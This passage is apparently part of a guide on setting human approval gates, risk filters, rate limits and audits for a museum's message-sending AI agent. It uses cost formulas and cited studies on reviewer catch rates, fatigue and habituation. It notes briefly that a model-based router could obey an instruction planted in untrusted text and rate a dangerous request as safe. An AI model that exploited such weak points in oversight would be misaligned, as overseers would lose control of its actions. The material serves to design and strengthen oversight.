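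Suppose that 0.5% of the museum's messages are bad, that a bad message costs $500 if it goes out, and that wrongly stopping a good one costs $5. The officer catches 60% of bad messages and wrongly stops 2% of good ones, while a checking program catches 80% and wrongly stops 10%. Mistakes then cost an average of $1.10 per message with the officer and $1.00 with the program. The program misses half as many bad messages, but its additional false alarms offset most of the savings. The comparison leaves out the cost of the officer's time; including it would favour the program.

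A museum deciding whether to have an approval gate at all can compare it with letting everything through. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *r* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the loss from a bad action, and *c* the cost of review and delay. Per action, the gate is worth:

*p*·*r*·*L* − *c*

Suppose the museum's agent now also answers visitors' questions and sends 200 messages a day, with *p* = 0.5%, *L* = $500 and *c* = $1. These figures and all the other inputs to the museum's calculations are invented, except for one catch rate, 13.6%. Anthropic measured that rate when testers approved or refused dangerous shell commands in Claude Code, and it may not hold for a press officer reading emails.

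- If the reviewer catches 80% of bad messages, the gate prevents $2.00 of damage per message and costs $1.00, for a gain of $1.00.
- If the reviewer catches 13.6%, it prevents $0.34 of damage and still costs $1.00, for a loss of $0.66.

Over a day, the first gate gains $200 and the second loses $132. The gate breaks even at a catch rate of 40%, so the museum needs to know whether its officer's rate is above or below that. It could get a rough estimate by planting known errors in the queue.

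The formula leaves out the good messages that the reviewer stops. If *f* is the false alarm rate and *k* the cost of stopping a good message, the museum has to subtract (1 − *p*)·*f*·*k*. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a cost of $4, the better gate's gain falls from $1.00 to $0.80. If stopping a good message costs $20, perhaps because some visitors go elsewhere, the gain falls to half a cent.

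A similar trade-off applies when an automated critic interrupts an agent mid-task. According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), interrupting helps only if the chance of failure exceeds *d* ÷ (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the share of failing runs that it saves and *d* is the share of successful runs that it spoils. This is the same formula as LookOut's threshold, with spoiled runs as the harm and saved runs as the benefit. A critic that saves 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones should interrupt only when failure is more than 25% likely. Even with an ideal critic, the gains were only about one to three percentage points.

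The museum also has to estimate *p*, which takes more data than it might expect. With a catch rate of 80%, the gate breaks even when 0.25% of messages are bad. A trial with 300 clean drafts would rule out an error rate above 1%, but the museum would need about 1,200 clean drafts, or six days' worth, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.25%.

### Sending only the risky messages to a person

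A reviewer who knows only the average error rate has little reason to check one message and skip the next. *Counting the Bandages* gave AI reviewers a task in which checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes and an error that got through meant ten hours lost. Checking everything was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the AI reviewer checked either all the figures or none, and the switch from none to all came near the 4.5% rate.

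The museum can do better with a filter that sorts messages by risk. Suppose the filter sends 20 of the day's 200 messages to a reviewer, and these include 80% of the bad ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the bad messages in that group, the museum stops 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all bad messages. The review costs $20 a day, compared with $200 for reviewing every message.

The net gain is $220 a day, slightly more than the $200 from having a reviewer with an 80% catch rate read everything. The filter concentrates the errors, so 4% of queued messages are bad instead of 0.5%, and each review prevents an average of $12 of damage. Among the other 180 messages, about one in 900 is bad, and reviewing one would prevent $0.33 of damage at a cost of $1.00.

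Even a perfect reviewer can stop at most 80% of bad messages, because the filter never sends the other 20% to the queue. The museum should sometimes check messages that the filter let through, or it won't know what the filter misses.

The public body that Safin and Balta describe made this kind of change to its document-sorting agent. The original design allowed for an expert to confirm every email before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert.

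Confidence can be a poor guide to risk, though. *READY or Not* (2026) compared how sure AI systems were of their verdicts with how often they were right. Their "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. Their verdicts that a case was medically ambiguous were right only 34% of the time, yet their average confidence was still 80%. A single cut-off at 75% could let many of those ambiguous cases through.

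A stricter reliability target can also require much more review. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 would have needed people to review 0.8% of cases at the lowest of three targets, 22.4% at the next and 37.9% at the highest. A museum that plans for 20 reviews a day may need several times as many if it raises its target slightly.

The errors that remain after routing also matter. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in company filings. It handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically and left the other 52 for people, but 1.94% of the automatic results were wrong. This is a good result for some purposes, but the error rate is almost four times the one the museum started with.

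*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends routing by fixed rules. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could follow an instruction in that text to rate a dangerous request as safe. The museum's rules could hold any message that names a donor, contains an attachment, goes to more than fifty people or gives a date that isn't in the calendar.

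A reviewer's time is sometimes better spent on messages other than the riskiest ones. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank items by review value, which they calculate as risk × how easily someone can fix the error × impact ÷ the effort of reviewing it. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but about 102 of the answers chosen by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

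However, the second queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. An approval gate can avoid this weakness, because the officer can stop a false statement about a donor without knowing how to rewrite it. The museum should therefore consider how likely the officer is to recognise an error, not how easily they could fix it.

### When each mistake costs $50,000

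Suppose the 200 messages go to donors and business partners, and a bad one costs $50,000 instead of $500. The weak gate now prevents an average of $34 of damage per message at a cost of $1, but it still catches only 13.6% of the bad messages and lets through the other 86.4%. The table gives daily figures for both sizes of loss, excluding the cost of false alarms.

| Arrangement | Bad messages stopped | Net gain at $500 | Damage remaining at $500 | Net gain at $50,000 | Damage remaining at $50,000 |
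|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | $0 | $500 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Review everything, weak reviewer | 13.6% | −$132 | $432 | $6,600 | $43,200 |
| Review everything, strong reviewer | 80% | $200 | $100 | $39,800 | $10,000 |
| Filter, then reviewer | 48% | $220 | $260 | $23,980 | $26,000 |

The filter has the highest net gain when a mistake costs $500, but the strong reviewer's net gain is far higher than the filter's when a mistake costs $50,000. At that cost, even the messages that the filter marks as safe are worth reviewing.

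The formula only compares having a gate with having none, so a gate that pays for itself may still leave the agent too unsafe to use. If the agent saves the museum $5 of work on each message, it is worth $1,000 a day, much less than the damage that remains under any of these arrangements. The museum should then have people write the messages themselves, or reduce the agent's error rate before letting it send anything.

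### What the average hides

An average of one bad message a day could mean an isolated mistake every day, or a faulty template that spoils all 200 messages on one day in 200. The formula gives the same result for both, but an officer who catches one copy of a repeated error can stop the rest. If each message were an independent chance to notice the error, even an officer with a catch rate of 13.6% would have a 95% chance of catching the template within the first 20 messages. But if the officer can't see the fact that exposes the mistake, they will miss it in all 200.

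Averages also treat a guaranteed loss of $500 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $50,000. A museum with $30,000 in the bank can survive losing $500 but perhaps not $50,000. Money can't repair some harm, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a refund doesn't prove that an action's consequences are limited. For example, a visitor whose ticket is refunded has still lost the train fare and the day.

Whether a reviewer seems worthwhile can depend on whose losses the museum counts. If $490 of the $500 loss from a mistake falls on visitors and the museum counts only its own $10, even the strong reviewer appears to lose $0.96 per message. The museum would then remove a gate that gains $1.00 per message when visitors' losses are included.

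The formula also assumes that *r* and *c* stay the same however many messages arrive. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show why delays rise steeply as reviewers approach capacity. If messages arrive at random, each review takes two minutes and the officer works an eight-hour day, their formula gives an average wait of 5 minutes at 200 messages a day and 23 minutes at 230. At 240, the queue keeps growing. In their model, it makes sense for an overloaded reviewer to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each.

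There is some evidence that this makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Catch rates may also fall as people get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the period to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality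 of their code.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models how a reviewer's catch rate falls with fatigue. In the model, with a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%. The museum would have to measure its own officer's catch rate at different workloads before relying on a figure like 72%.

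### Other ways to limit the damage

A *veto window* saves time because the officer doesn't have to answer every request. The catch rate becomes *r* times the share of messages the officer opens before they go out. If the officer opens a quarter of the messages and catches 80% of the errors in them, the officer stops 20% of bad messages. The museum can raise that rate by using the filter to choose which messages the officer opens. Messages still go out when the officer is away, which is acceptable for routine replies but not for accusations.

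*Rate limits* reduce the loss from repeated errors. If the agent can send only 20 messages an hour and a visitor reports a faulty template after two hours, 40 people will have received the faulty message instead of 4,000. But a limit would delay an urgent closure notice, so the museum would need a way to lift it for mailings that a person has approved.

Limiting how much the agent sends can also keep the reviewer from being overloaded. Naito argues that when the number of items keeps growing by a fixed percentage, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. If the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Capping the number of items removes that growth, although the workload can still rise if each item takes longer to review. Naito writes about patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A cap should be easier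 for the museum to introduce because it controls how much its agent sends.

*Recipient lists* let the mail tool reject any unlisted address, whatever the agent tries to do, without taking up any of the officer's time. A list won't correct a wrong date, and a listed address isn't suitable for every message. For example, a supplier may be listed to receive invoices but shouldn't be sent the donor database.

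*Sampling after the fact* checks messages that have already been sent, so it can only stop a fault from continuing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the items are bad. By the same calculation, if only 0.5% of its messages were bad, the museum would need 919 audits, which would take more than six weeks at 20 a day. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find a broken template, but the museum needs a filter to catch rare mistakes.

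Recipients can also help catch mistakes if they have an easy way to report them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving each action an identifier and linking public contact points to the record of that action. The museum could put a reference number in every automated email, so that a visitor who replies "we never booked this" reaches someone who can see what the agent did and stop it from doing the same to others.

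### A level for each action

The museum can use these calculations to set a level on the 1978 scale for each kind of action. Refunds are the easiest case because the amount limits the direct loss. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of those and each review costs $1, reviewing a refund breaks even at $125. The museum could let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without review, with a daily total to limit repeated errors. A person should make any decision to refuse a refund, because the customer bears the loss.

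Sending routine replies without approval is harder to justify, because AWS lists external communications among the operations that need stricter approval. It allows standing permission for routine operations if each permission is narrow, but says riskier operations should either be excluded from standing permission or be reconfirmed at set intervals. The museum could give its agent standing permission to answer questions about opening hours and tickets, and review that permission every three months.

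The calculation hardly matters for press statements. The museum issues perhaps two a month, so reviewing them carefully takes little time, and a false statement could do harm that nobody can limit or undo. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no means of sending them.

The table assumes that the agent has already done well in a trial where it only drafted.

| Action | Level | What happens | Why | Other controls |
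|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | 7: act, then report | The agent sends it and lists it in a daily summary | Colleagues can spot and correct most mistakes | Staff addresses only; no personnel or donor records |
| Routine reply | 7, or 5 if the filter flags it | The agent answers standard questions and holds the rest for approval | Most errors are cheap, and reviewing every reply would overload the officer | Replies only to people who wrote first; hourly limit; weekly sample |
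| Public post | 5: act on approval | The officer checks the draft against the calendar or another source before releasing it | One error can reach thousands of people, and a correction won't reach them all | A program checks dates; a second person can approve when the officer is away |
| Refund | 7 up to $100, 5 above that | The agent pays small refunds that match a booking; a person approves larger ones and decides all refusals | The amount limits the museum's loss on each refund | Original payment card only; one refund per booking; daily total |
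| Press statement | 4: suggest only | The agent drafts it, two people check it, and one of them sends it | Serious harm to others is possible, and there are few statements to review | No access to the press list or the account that sends statements |
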